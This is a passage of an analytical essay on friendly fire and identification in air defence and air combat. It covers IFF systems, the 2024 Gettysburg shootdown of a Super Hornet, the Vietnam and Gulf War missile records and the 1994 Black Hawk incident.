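In the mass raid, the same look has no value, because even three readings of "friend" in a row would not justify holding fire. One more reading cannot change the decision, so waiting for it only does harm. The two cases have the same sensor and the same stakes, and differ only in the share of friendly traffic.

A force can also reduce what it stands to lose by waiting. Brookings describes a proposal for "tactical patience" by Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report for the Center for Naval Analyses. An uncrewed system would move closer to find out whether a threat exists, at the risk of being destroyed by the enemy. If missing a threat means losing a drone instead of a crew, *G* is much smaller. Reducing *G* from 100 times the harm of a wrong shot to the same harm would raise the threshold in the Iraqi sky from 40 to 4,000. Autonomy can therefore be a reason to fire later, as long as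 the drone is not protecting people who would die if it waited.

### When every look repeats the same mistake

In the table of looks, each reading was treated as independent of the others, but real readings often share a cause. If an aircraft's transponder is broken, it won't answer any of ten identification requests, and ten failures to reply provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 has a fault that makes every look read "enemy". The evidence ratio then cannot exceed 100, however many readings agree, because at least 1% of friends would produce the same readings. With 4,000 friends per enemy, the chance that the object is an enemy cannot rise above 2.4%. A crew that treated the readings as independent would be 94% sure after five looks, even though waiting had added little information.

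A different kind of evidence removes this ceiling, such as a second radar at another angle or a call to a headquarters that knows the flight plans. In Iraq, Patriot batteries often lacked such evidence. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification system "performed very poorly" and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own battalion. Extra seconds therefore helped an isolated battery less than the theory predicts.

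Software can learn to allow for part of the problem. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural-network version of Wald's test that accounts for correlations between successive video frames. On three video databases, the network was more accurate than the other classifiers tested and needed fewer frames, which is good evidence that better statistics can improve speed and accuracy together. However, this method does not help with a fault that never appeared in the training videos.

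### Fast and accurate decisions in the laboratory

Brains face the same trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews evidence from insects, rodents and primates and calls the trade-off a seemingly "inescapable property of choice behavior". *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* explains that a standard model of quick choices, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit, is a special case of Wald's test. In the experiments behind *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats watched lights flash on two sides and could choose a side at any time. Flashes were more likely on the side with the reward. Over more than 514,000 trials, most rats chose the rewarded side more often when they waited longer.

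People also adjust to the base rate, and may adjust too much. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016), 30 students saw pictures of two military robots and had to press a key for one and do nothing for the other. As the share of pictures requiring a key press rose from 50% to 95%, the students responded faster and pressed more often when they should not have. In an earlier study by the same group, participants with simulated firearms faced actors playing friends and foes. They shot friends about equally often when 11% or 50% of the actors were foes, but much more often when 89% were.

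Some of this is sensible, since the firing threshold should fall when enemies are common. But errors rose more steeply than the share of foes, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that beyond some point firing becomes a habit that people struggle to interrupt.

Fear seems to have a similar effect. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants had to shoot if an opponent drew a gun and hold fire if he drew a phone. Under the threat of an electric shock, they shot armed opponents faster and more reliably. In the larger of the two studies, they also wrongly shot more of the opponents who had drawn phones. An electric shock is a mild danger compared with a missile attack, so the size of the effect in combat is unknown. An effect in this direction favours automation, because a program's threshold for shooting does not drop under fire.

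### When the mix changes within minutes

A fixed firing threshold is a drawback when the mix of traffic changes. The figure of 4,000 friends per enemy is an average over 30 days, and the ratio at any given moment can be very different. Just after a launch, a battery might have one missile and two friendly aircraft in view. If missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a wrong shot, the battery should then fire unless the evidence favours "friend" by more than 50 to 1. Ten minutes later the missile is gone, a stream of aircraft is coming home, and the threshold should return to 40 to 1 or higher in favour of "enemy". That is a change of at least 2,000 times, with the same sensor.

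A battery needs launch warnings, flight schedules and other radars' tracks to work out the current mix of friendly and hostile traffic, because it cannot tell this from the object it is trying to classify. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which help by concentrating friendly aircraft in known places. But an opponent who learns where the corridors are can send a missile down one. A faked launch warning can also make a battery lower its threshold for firing just as friendly aircraft arrive.

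The board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with batteries fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, and it wanted operators to have more control over the system. More control gives them a chance to notice that the raid is over, but it also adds seconds of delay, which matter most during the raid.

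## Friendly-fire records and the limits of electronic identification

Collected anecdotes cannot show how common friendly fire is, because nobody knows how many cases the collector missed, and the people involved often had reasons to keep quiet. In 1758 George Washington's detachment and another British one fired on each other in fog at dusk, killing at least 13 men. Washington left the circumstances out of his report the next day. For decades, military writers put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. Charles Shrader, an Army lieutenant colonel who gathered a large collection of historical cases in *Amicicide* (1982), used that figure too. If that figure were right, a commander could treat such deaths as a minor drawback of fighting quickly.

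*Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examines the few campaigns in which doctors or Army researchers had traced the causes of casualties. The table gives friendly fire's share of US losses.

| Campaign | Share of deaths | Share of wounded |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 24% (35 of 148) | 15% (72 of 467) |

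The Second World War figures leave out accidents with weapons, while the Gulf figures include a few malfunctions. For Vietnam, researchers had no direct count, so they looked for wounds from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to US or allied troops, such as the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine. Those four alone caused 11% of US casualties.

Even these surveys may undercount friendly fire. Doctors who autopsied 91 of the men killed at Bougainville attributed 24% of those deaths to friendly fire, compared with 15% for the campaign as a whole. In the Gulf War, only US tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could prove cases that nobody would have noticed in 1944. Some of the apparent rise by 1991 is therefore due to better detection.

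Much of the rest of the difference comes from how the share is calculated. If friendly fire kills *F* people and everything else in combat kills *E*, friendly fire's share is *F*/(*F* + *E*), which rises when the enemy kills fewer people. In 1991 *F* was 35 and *E* was 113. If the Iraqis had killed 1,715 Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 2% of the total, which matches the old rule of thumb. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that friendly fire in the Gulf was no worse than in earlier wars by any absolute measure.

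Friendly fire looks much less significant when compared with enemy losses. US forces killed perhaps 20,000 Iraqis or more, so they killed one of their own for roughly every 570 enemies. In the square-law example given earlier, a force that doubled its kill rate lost the whole benefit only if it killed one friend for every two enemies. Direct losses in the Gulf War were far below that rate. The Office of Technology Assessment's historical review also found no battle in which friendly fire had clearly reversed the outcome. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the counterclaim, that a fast force loses because it shoots too many of its own people.

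The indirect harm from friendly fire may be greater than the direct harm. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned lists hesitation to operate in poor visibility, reluctance to call on supporting weapons and loss of initiative among the after-effects, all of which reduce tempo. At the Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942, an American admiral ordered his ships to stop firing because he feared they were hitting each other. They stopped for four minutes, in which each light cruiser could have fired about 600 rounds at its previous rate. Enemies have also exploited this fear. In January 1945, German tanks waited for an American barrage to begin before firing on the leading US battalion, which assumed that American shells were falling short and had the barrage halted.

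Stricter rules about when to fire reduce friendly losses, but beyond some point they let the enemy kill more people than the rules save. In 1991 US commanders kept Patriot batteries from firing at aircraft. No ground unit shot down a friendly aircraft, but Patriot contributed essentially nothing to defence against Iraqi aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it controlled the sky.

Better identification would prevent only some of these accidents. In 58 cases from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which troops fired directly at targets, the Army blamed misidentification for 26% and poor coordination for 45%. A RAND study of mock battles at an Army training centre examined 18 cases in which vehicles "killed" friends. Knowing where neighbouring units were would have prevented half of them, and knowing where individual vehicles were would have prevented another third. Preventing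 the remaining sixth, in which friends and enemies were close together, would have required an electronic way to tell them apart. Aircraft are harder to identify because they move quickly and a radar operator usually sees only a track on a screen.

### How IFF works and why silence proves little

In the Mark XII, the US identification system that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1993, an interrogator on the ship or battery sends radio pulses at 1.03 gigahertz in the direction its radar is pointing. A transponder on the aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz. Because the pulses went in one direction, the operator can tell which object replied.

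In the older modes, the question is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines what kind of reply the transponder gives. The reply has 12 time slots, each with or without a pulse, so there are 4,096 (2¹²) possible replies. This is enough to tell aircraft apart but is poor protection against an enemy, who can send the same question to make aircraft reveal themselves or copy a reply to pass as a friend.

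Mode 4 adds encryption. Its interrogation signal has four timing pulses followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder replies only to valid signals, sending three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The interrogator and transponder both need the current secret key. An enemy who cannot break the code may still record a genuine signal and replay it before the key changes. To prevent this, engineers designed a successor, the Mark XV, to change its codes as often as once a second, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1990.

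Mode 5, which is also encrypted, eventually replaced Mode 4. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system, describes how Aegis uses it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before a cruiser fires a missile, Aegis automatically sends the target a Mode 5 challenge and blocks the crew from firing if the target replies correctly.

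Electronic identification can prevent an attack on a friend only if the friend's reply gets through, and it can fail to for many reasons. The transponder may have broken down, or the crew may have loaded the wrong key. Jamming can drown out the question or the answer. An ally may lack compatible equipment or current keys, which governments hesitate to share with a partner who could later become an opponent. Some Army air-defence units in Europe found the keys so hard to handle that they trained too little with the system.

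Forces may also choose not to transmit, because a question can give away the shooter's position and an answer can give away the aircraft's. At Cape Esperance, for example, American ships flashed coloured recognition lights to identify themselves to each other. The Japanese admiral had been slow to return fire because he thought his own side was shooting at him, but the lights showed him that the ships were American.

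A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend because an enemy should not be able to produce one. Friends sometimes fail to reply too, so silence suggests an enemy more strongly when such failures are rare. Suppose ten friendly aircraft and one missile are in the area, and 2% of friends fail to reply. A silent contact is then 83% likely to be the missile.

If the fault is in the ship's own equipment, every friendly contact appears silent, so silence carries no information and a silent contact is only 9% likely to be the missile. A crew that knows about the fault will look for other evidence, but otherwise it will still believe the probability is 83%, and querying the contact again will not help.

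Positive evidence of an enemy has to come from elsewhere, such as an aircraft's radar emissions or the details of its radar echo. Even this evidence can mislead when both sides use the same equipment. In 1991, Syria fought on the coalition's side with the same types of Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France and Iraq flew the same type of aircraft.

How a crew treats an aircraft that doesn't reply depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that state when it may fire. Air forces defending a large area usually assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, since another layer of defence can catch it later. Around an aircraft carrier, the US Navy's wartime practice was to require an approaching aircraft to show that it was friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker could disable a ship with thousands of people aboard. This makes sense when *G*, the loss from missing a threat, is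 very large, but it also means that a returning pilot's life depends on the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft.

### Five minutes aboard the Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024 local time (about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December), the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and destroyed one. The cruiser was running air defence in the Red Sea for the carrier's group of ships, which was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. A Navy investigation released in December 2025 found that the accident was entirely avoidable (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

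Hours earlier, at around 5 p.m., the carrier had launched strikes on Yemen. From about 6 until just after 9, the force was without Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis answered the strikes sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, some messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed, according to Seck.

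The belief that no friendly aircraft were left in the air did more damage than any misjudged threshold. Even a careful crew will fire if it believes this, because every contact must then be an enemy.

Several other things went wrong at the same time. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew kept the coverage of the ship's main radar reduced until shortly before the shots. The E-2D, the fleet's airborne surveillance aircraft, had a faulty radar. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the crew was also changing shifts in the combat information center, the room from which it directs the ship in combat. The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

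The two men in the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone they had been looking for. Then it turned towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the missile explode after his parachute had opened. Also at 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the display where an enemy missile was supposed to be, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

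Within about a minute, the cruiser fired a second missile. The crew of the other jet had just seen the first explosion, and their pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile. Its motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's battle watch captain, who had the authority to stop the shooting, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

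Scharre worries about this delay in supervised weapons. The Gettysburg fired only two missiles, but a weapon firing every ten seconds could have fired nearly 30 in the time the watch captain took, if it had found that many targets.

The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old data, did not show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from other sensors. The sailors on duty did not know it was failing, so, like the crew in the example above, they treated a fault in their own ship as evidence about the aircraft. Navy officials later said that the problem in linking IFF to other systems affected ships across the fleet, TWZ reported. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis.

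Too little training with the strike group made it harder for the crew to recover. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, and one official complained that the group never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. The cruiser reached the area three days before the accident and took no part in planning the strikes. Many of those on watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

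Investigators still held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. The force had enough time to identify the aircraft correctly but failed to use it, which weakens any claim that the threat's speed made the mistake unavoidable. It also weakens the claim that slowing down is enough, because a few more seconds watching the same faulty display would have changed nothing.

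U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully, and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention the equipment. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that the defective systems made misidentification likely and that the watch team was not proficient enough to prevent it.

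The investigation treats both shots as the captain's decision, so Aegis was not firing in automatic mode. The computers' role is less certain. Eyer, writing before the Navy released its findings and relying on unnamed sources, says that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the electronic warfare team tended to get stuck in the ship's software. By his account, one operator received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but the ship then lost track of the jet and labelled it a missile when it reappeared. He says another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report never got through.

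If Station HYPO's account is right, the automatic safeguard failed without anybody noticing, and a fully autonomous ship with the same software would probably have fired too. The people's one advantage was that some of them had information the computer lacked. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly. But nobody acted on the announcement in time. A network that reliably passed on the first operator's identification would have protected the pilots better than the people did.

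### Losses in the war with Iran

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, attributed the losses to apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*).

Footage described in a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news shows a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and analysts thought it was consistent with a short-range, heat-seeking missile. This suggests that a pilot may have fired from within sight of the target, which would make the case about human recognition and coordination between allies. Many people had assumed that a Patriot battery was responsible, which would fit the accidents of 2003 and suggest that automation was involved. If a battery fired in automatic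 mode, the case would be direct evidence about autonomous weapons. The footage is unverified, and "air defences" could mean a fighter or a battery, so the case should not yet count for or against automation.

An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 and was in good condition afterwards. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran had launched several drones and missiles at shipping and US forces in the area just before the crash, and the command called the setting "highly dynamic" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

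An anonymous US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. But it was unclear whether anything had hit it before the pilot ejected, and the full investigation was still under way. The preliminary finding does not establish what kind of aircraft fired, what its IFF showed, or how much of the targeting its software did. The prevalence of drones in this war is not enough reason to blame automation, since US fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 without any autonomous weapon.

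According to Abraham, the Pentagon has since announced that it will say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Such labels affect what historians can count later. During the Vietnam War, the military filed these casualties under "accidental self-destruction" or "misadventure", which is one reason researchers had to identify them from the wounds.

### The missing denominator

Abraham counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in nine months of war with Iran. That figure cannot show how reliable the defences were, because it leaves out the enemy drones and missiles that defenders correctly shot down and the many friendly flights they let pass.

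The friendly-fire record can look much better or worse depending on the denominator. Around the time of the Gettysburg accident, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Adding the two missiles fired at friendly aircraft makes six known engagements, a third of them mistaken. But Seck reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. One lost jet looks like a small loss against that total, although some of those attacks may not have required the Navy to fire.

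Friendly-fire records can also understate the danger when they leave out near misses. Central Command's first statement on the Gettysburg incident mentioned only the jet that was lost, so a count based on it would have missed the second aircraft, which survived by a few plane lengths, and the third, which the ship had targeted. A weapon that often targets friendly forces can therefore have a clean record if it usually misses or its crew usually stops it in time.

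Casualty records can't show what would have happened if a crew had acted faster or slower. When a ship destroys a real missile with ten seconds to spare, the log records a success, but not whether the crew could have used five of those seconds to check again. When a crew waits and the unknown contact turns out to be a friendly craft returning, there is usually no incident to record.

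## Visual identification rules in air combat from Vietnam to the Gulf War

American fighters carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, over both North Vietnam and Iraq. In Vietnam, crews usually had to see an aircraft before they fired at it, while in 1991 they often fired at aircraft they had not seen. Comparing the two wars can help show what crews lose when they must take longer to check a target, but the comparison is imperfect because engineers had rebuilt much of the missile in between and the enemy was different.

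### Why crews had to look first

The Sparrow missile's designers expected it to stop Soviet bombers. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) explains that they assumed controllers would know where every friendly aircraft was, so a fighter could safely fire from ten nautical miles (about 18.5 kilometres) or more. In Vietnam, the targets were small, agile MiG fighters that were often too low or too far away for American radar stations to follow. On a typical day, a few MiGs flew among hundreds of American aircraft.

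IFF could not reliably tell American aircraft from MiGs. Suppose 200 American aircraft and four MiGs are in the air, and 5% of the Americans fail to answer a query. Ten American aircraft and four MiGs are then silent, so a silent contact is only 29% likely to be a MiG. By the firing rule given earlier, shooting at it makes sense only if the benefit of destroying a MiG is at least two and a half times the harm of shooting down a friend. The 5% is Stillion's assumption for 1991 equipment, and 1960s electronics failed more often.

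So crews flew closer to look. They did this partly out of habit and partly because their rules of engagement required it at some times and places. The U.S. Air Force's *Aces and Aerial Victories* (1976), an official history, calls the rules "stringent" and mentions periodic exceptions. Stillion reports that crews were extremely reluctant to fire at aircraft they couldn't see, regardless of the rules.

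Visual identification rules kept American crews in Vietnam from using most of their radar's range. The best fighter radars of the mid-1960s detected aircraft at about 15 nautical miles, but a pilot searching by eye could rely on spotting one only at about two. In Stillion's example of a pilot scanning a small sector of sky, a single glance has a one in 450 chance of catching an aircraft seven miles away and a one in five chance at two miles. A radar contact helped a good deal by telling the crew where to look, but they still could not tell whose aircraft a distant speck was. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 1,000 knots cover the 13 miles between radar range and visual range in 47 seconds, and the last two miles, where the MiG pilot could also see the American, in seven.

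The long-range missile still had some value even when nobody fired it. North Vietnamese pilots had to allow for a distant shot, and Stillion says this changed their tactics and made the pilots less effective.

### The Sparrow's record

Tests before the Vietnam War had led the services to expect a 71% success rate for the Sparrow missile. From 1965 to 1968, 27 of 340 Sparrows hit (8%), and in the campaigns of 1972 and early 1973, 29 of 272 did (11%). Stillion takes these figures from Marshall Michel's history of the air war. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005) uses slightly different counts, which cover all radar-guided missiles, nearly all of them Sparrows. It also separates out the shots from beyond visual range, which for the wars before 1991 generally means more than five nautical miles.

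| War | Missiles fired | Kills | Fired beyond visual range | Kills from those shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 26 (8%) | 33 | 0 |
| US in Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 30 (11%) | 28 | 2 |
| Israel, 1973 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 4 | 1 |
| Israel over Lebanon, 1982 | 23 | 12 (52%) | 5 | 1 |
| US in the Gulf War, 1991 | 88 | 24 (27%) | at most 59 | 5 to 16 |

Crews in Vietnam took 61 shots from beyond visual range, about 10% of their total, and two of them brought down aircraft. Higby notes a slight possibility that one of those aircraft was an American F-4. Within visual range, 54 of 536 shots succeeded, about three times the success rate of the longer-range shots.

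At the success rate of the long shots that crews did take, another hundred would have destroyed about three MiGs, so the rule seems to have done less harm than the loss of range suggests. Crews might have done better with more practice, or if they had been free to choose when to fire, but the missile had serious faults that no change of rules could fix. It often malfunctioned, and the crew had to keep the fighter's nose pointed at the target until impact because the missile homed in on the reflection of the fighter's radar. The radar beam could also alert a target pilot who had a warning receiver, and a longer shot gave him more time to dodge.

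### Making the MiGs identify themselves

In 1967 the Israelis recovered Soviet-made IFF transponders from MiGs they had shot down. The US Air Force used them to develop Combat Tree, a device that read the transponders' replies, and had fitted it to some of its F-4Ds by 1971. In passive mode, Combat Tree picked up the replies MiGs sent when North Vietnamese ground radar queried them. In active mode, it triggered the replies by sending the query itself. According to Stillion, a crew could identify a MiG up to 60 nautical miles away, far beyond the range of the F-4's own radar.

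With ordinary IFF, crews had to judge whether an aircraft that did not reply was hostile. Combat Tree detected replies from the MiGs' own transponders, a signal that friendly aircraft had no reason to send. Suppose that only half of the four MiGs in the earlier example reply, and that one American aircraft in 10,000 produces a false reading. A contact that gives the enemy reply is then 99% likely to be a MiG, compared with 29% for one that merely fails to answer ordinary IFF. The crew could fire on a contact that gave the enemy reply without seeing it, provided they matched the reply to the right radar contact and no friendly aircraft was close by. A MiG pilot could defeat the device by switching off his transponder, but his own controllers would then have had more trouble telling him from the Americans.

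Combat Tree had little visible effect on the overall record. Crews took about 10% of their shots from beyond visual range both before and after it arrived. Both long-range kills came in the later period, but if two kills had been distributed at random among the 61 shots, both would have fallen in that period about one time in five. Only some fighters carried the device. Radar aircraft called EC-121s eventually had similar equipment that worked at up to 175 miles, but their mission crews of about five had poor communications links and could not reliably pass the information to the fighters.

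The Air Force also tried to extend the range of visual identification. It mounted a stabilised telescope with a television camera on the wing of later F-4Es, which let the crew recognise a fighter at ten nautical miles or more. The crew could then obey a visual identification rule and still fire from a distance.

### Two confirmations over Iraq

By 1991 the United States had a much better radar aircraft, the E-3 AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), which carried 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists. From orbits over Saudi Arabia and Turkey, its crews could detect Iraqi aircraft as they took off from about three quarters of Iraq's air bases. They could identify these aircraft as hostile by where they had taken off, whatever their transponders did. Stillion examined the coalition's 33 victories over fixed-wing aircraft. In 27 of them, AWACS crews had located and identified the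 target before the fighters detected it, on average when it was still more than 70 nautical miles from the fighters.

F-15 crews could also recognise an aircraft's type from its radar echo. The spinning blades inside a jet engine leave a pattern in the echo that differs between engine models, and a computer on the fighter compared the pattern with a library of known ones. When both sides flew the same type of aircraft, this method could not tell friend from enemy.

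Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, required two independent confirmations that a target was hostile before a crew could fire from beyond visual range. His deputy for operations, Major General John Corder, told Carpenter (1995) that "being unknown was not a reason to shoot". Carpenter's *Joint Operations in the Gulf War* describes the resulting argument between the Air Force and the Navy. Most Air Force fighters could get both confirmations on their own. The Navy's F-14 could query IFF but had no advanced way to recognise aircraft types, while the F/A-18 could recognise types but not query IFF. The Navy wanted to keep the freer rules it used around its carriers, and the F-14's Phoenix missile could reach targets 55 or 60 miles away. Some naval officers suspected that the Air Force wanted the kills for itself.

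Accounts differ on whether pilots could fire on the basis of an AWACS identification alone. Carpenter writes that Air Force commanders would not rely on AWACS alone, since the positions it reported could be off by five or six miles. Stillion writes that pilots could attack anything an AWACS crew declared hostile and needed two sources only when the crew had not declared the target hostile. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) is closer to Stillion, at least on what happened in practice. For most of the F-15s' long-range shots, AWACS satisfied the rules by confirming that the target was hostile and that no friendly aircraft were near it.

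Sortie figures that Stillion cites for the fourth day of the war show why a second kind of evidence was so useful. The coalition flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq and the Iraqis flew 25. If 5% of the coalition's transponders had failed, about 40 friendly aircraft would have been silent, and a silent contact would have been only 38% likely to be Iraqi. If an engine check then recognised nine in ten Iraqi aircraft and mistook one friend in 50 for an enemy (invented figures), 97% of the silent contacts it identified as enemy would have been Iraqi. The engine check adds so much because a broken transponder doesn't make it less accurate.

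Reliable identification from another aircraft also saved time. On the first day of the Gulf War, a Navy radar aircraft warned Lieutenant Commander Mark Fox and three other F/A-18 pilots of two MiG-21s 15 nautical miles ahead. The two groups were closing at 1,200 knots, which put them 45 seconds apart. Within 20 seconds, Fox and one of the other pilots had each destroyed a MiG. If they had waited to identify the MiGs by sight at two miles, they would have had six seconds left.

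### Kills and friendly fire in 1991

The Air Power Survey counts 38 coalition victories, including five over helicopters, and lists 16 of the 38 as involving shots from beyond visual range. Stillion leaves out the helicopters and so counts 16 of 33. Higby objects that the survey's wording is vague, and that in some cases the long-range shot may have missed and a closer one succeeded. He is certain of only five long-range kills, made from 8.5 to 16 nautical miles. Even five kills in six weeks is more than crews made in the whole Vietnam War.

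Neither Stillion nor the U.S. Air Force survey found a case in which one coalition aircraft shot down another. An Iraqi MiG-29 is believed to have destroyed an Iraqi MiG-23 on the opening night. In one suspected American case that same night, the Navy lost an A-6 attack aircraft, and a Navy liaison officer aboard an AWACS reported that an F-14 seemed to have hit it. Corder still believed this after the war. Vice Admiral Stan Arthur, the naval commander, had the engagement reconstructed and ruled out a hit by the F-14. Carpenter, who interviewed Corder, Arthur and Horner, sides with Arthur.

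A record of 38 victories without shooting down a friendly aircraft is encouraging but too short to prove much. Even if, on average, 8% of the aircraft such a system destroyed were friendly, it would have about a one in 20 chance of matching that record.

### Was it the identification?

Improvements to the missile could also explain why the Sparrow hit more often in the Gulf War. Engineers had replaced its vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics, more than doubled its range and given it a better seeker. By Stillion's count, 34 of the 67 Sparrows that Air Force crews fired in 1991 hit, or 51%, nearly five times the rate of 1972. (His other figure, 79%, excludes missiles fired in unsuccessful engagements.) The heat-seeking Sidewinder is a useful comparison because crews fired it at short range in both wars. Its success rate more than tripled, from 19% to 67%. Most of the Sparrow's improvement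 therefore probably had little to do with identification.

Crews with a better missile did not necessarily fire it from long range, however. Over Lebanon in 1982, 52% of Israeli Sparrow shots scored a kill. The Israeli air force maintained that none were taken from beyond visual range, while Higby counts five out of 23. Israeli pilots mostly closed to within sight even though their missile worked and they were winning by 85 aircraft to none. American crews in 1991 had a similar missile but could also identify targets at a distance, and they fired from beyond visual range much more often. This suggests that crews fired from farther away because they could identify their targets, and that the better missile mainly improved their chance of hitting.

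Weaker opponents also helped. Higby says that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action once an American radar had locked on to them, because of poor training, faulty warning receivers or both. Long-range shots depend heavily on the target not evading. In January 1999, American F-15s and F-14s fired six radar-guided missiles, some of them newer and more expensive than the Sparrow, at two Iraqi MiG-25s that had entered a no-fly zone. All six missed, though there was little doubt that the aircraft were Iraqi, which shows that correct identification does not guarantee a hit. Stillion, however, thinks that the Iraqi air force of 1991 was probably better equipped relative to the Americans than the North Vietnamese had been, and many of its pilots had fought Iran.

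American training had also changed. Balloons to Drones' *The Ghosts of Vietnam* argues that new technology was much more effective in 1991 because the services had tied it closely to training and doctrine. Missile counts cannot separate this effect from the others.

The coalition also controlled the sky, flying about 160 combat sorties for every Iraqi one. AWACS radar aircraft could stay on station day and night because nobody seriously threatened them. Higby concludes that long-range combat "appears to work best in situations it is needed least". Against an enemy who could drive off or jam the radar aircraft, fighters would lose their best source of identification just as they needed to fire sooner. But the imbalance in numbers also made mistakes more likely, because very few of the aircraft in the sky were enemies, and crews still avoided such mistakes.

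The 1991 rules no longer required pilots to see the target, but they demanded more evidence than a missing IFF reply, and Horner turned down the Navy's request for something less strict. He agreed to let F-14s fire at long range where no allied aircraft were present, but his staff wrote the daily orders in a way that kept this from happening. Arthur believed that Phoenix missiles might have shot down more of the Iraqi aircraft that fled to Iran. Horner judged that the risk outweighed the benefit because the Iraqis posed so little threat. In the firing rule, *G* was small, so he could let some enemies go without much harm. A commander facing a strong air force would lose more by being equally cautious.

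### Two Black Hawks in 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone with the support of an AWACS aircraft. They found two slow contacts on radar, queried them and got no lasting friendly reply. This was partly because nobody had told the helicopter crews to change from the IFF code used outside the zone.

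The pilots then flew closer to identify the helicopters by eye, as crews over Vietnam had done. The leader flew past at about 450 knots, some 500 feet above the helicopters and 1,000 feet to one side, and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-made attack helicopters that Iraq also flew. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds from above and behind. The leader covered 1,000 feet relative to the helicopters in about two seconds. His wingman also made a pass and radioed "tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft, but the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

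The pilots had about eight minutes between the first radar contact and the first missile, far longer than Fox had in 1991, but the result was worse. A slower check is more accurate only if it adds something the earlier checks lacked. Both pilots believed that no coalition aircraft had entered the zone before them that morning, so they expected Iraqis both when they interpreted the failed IFF query and when they looked down at a camouflaged helicopter from a fast jet. The wingman's look could have been an independent check, but he never said what he thought the helicopters were.

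Controllers aboard the AWACS had tracked the Black Hawks as friendly earlier in the flight. Nobody radioed this to the fighters, though the call would have taken a few seconds.

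## Inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

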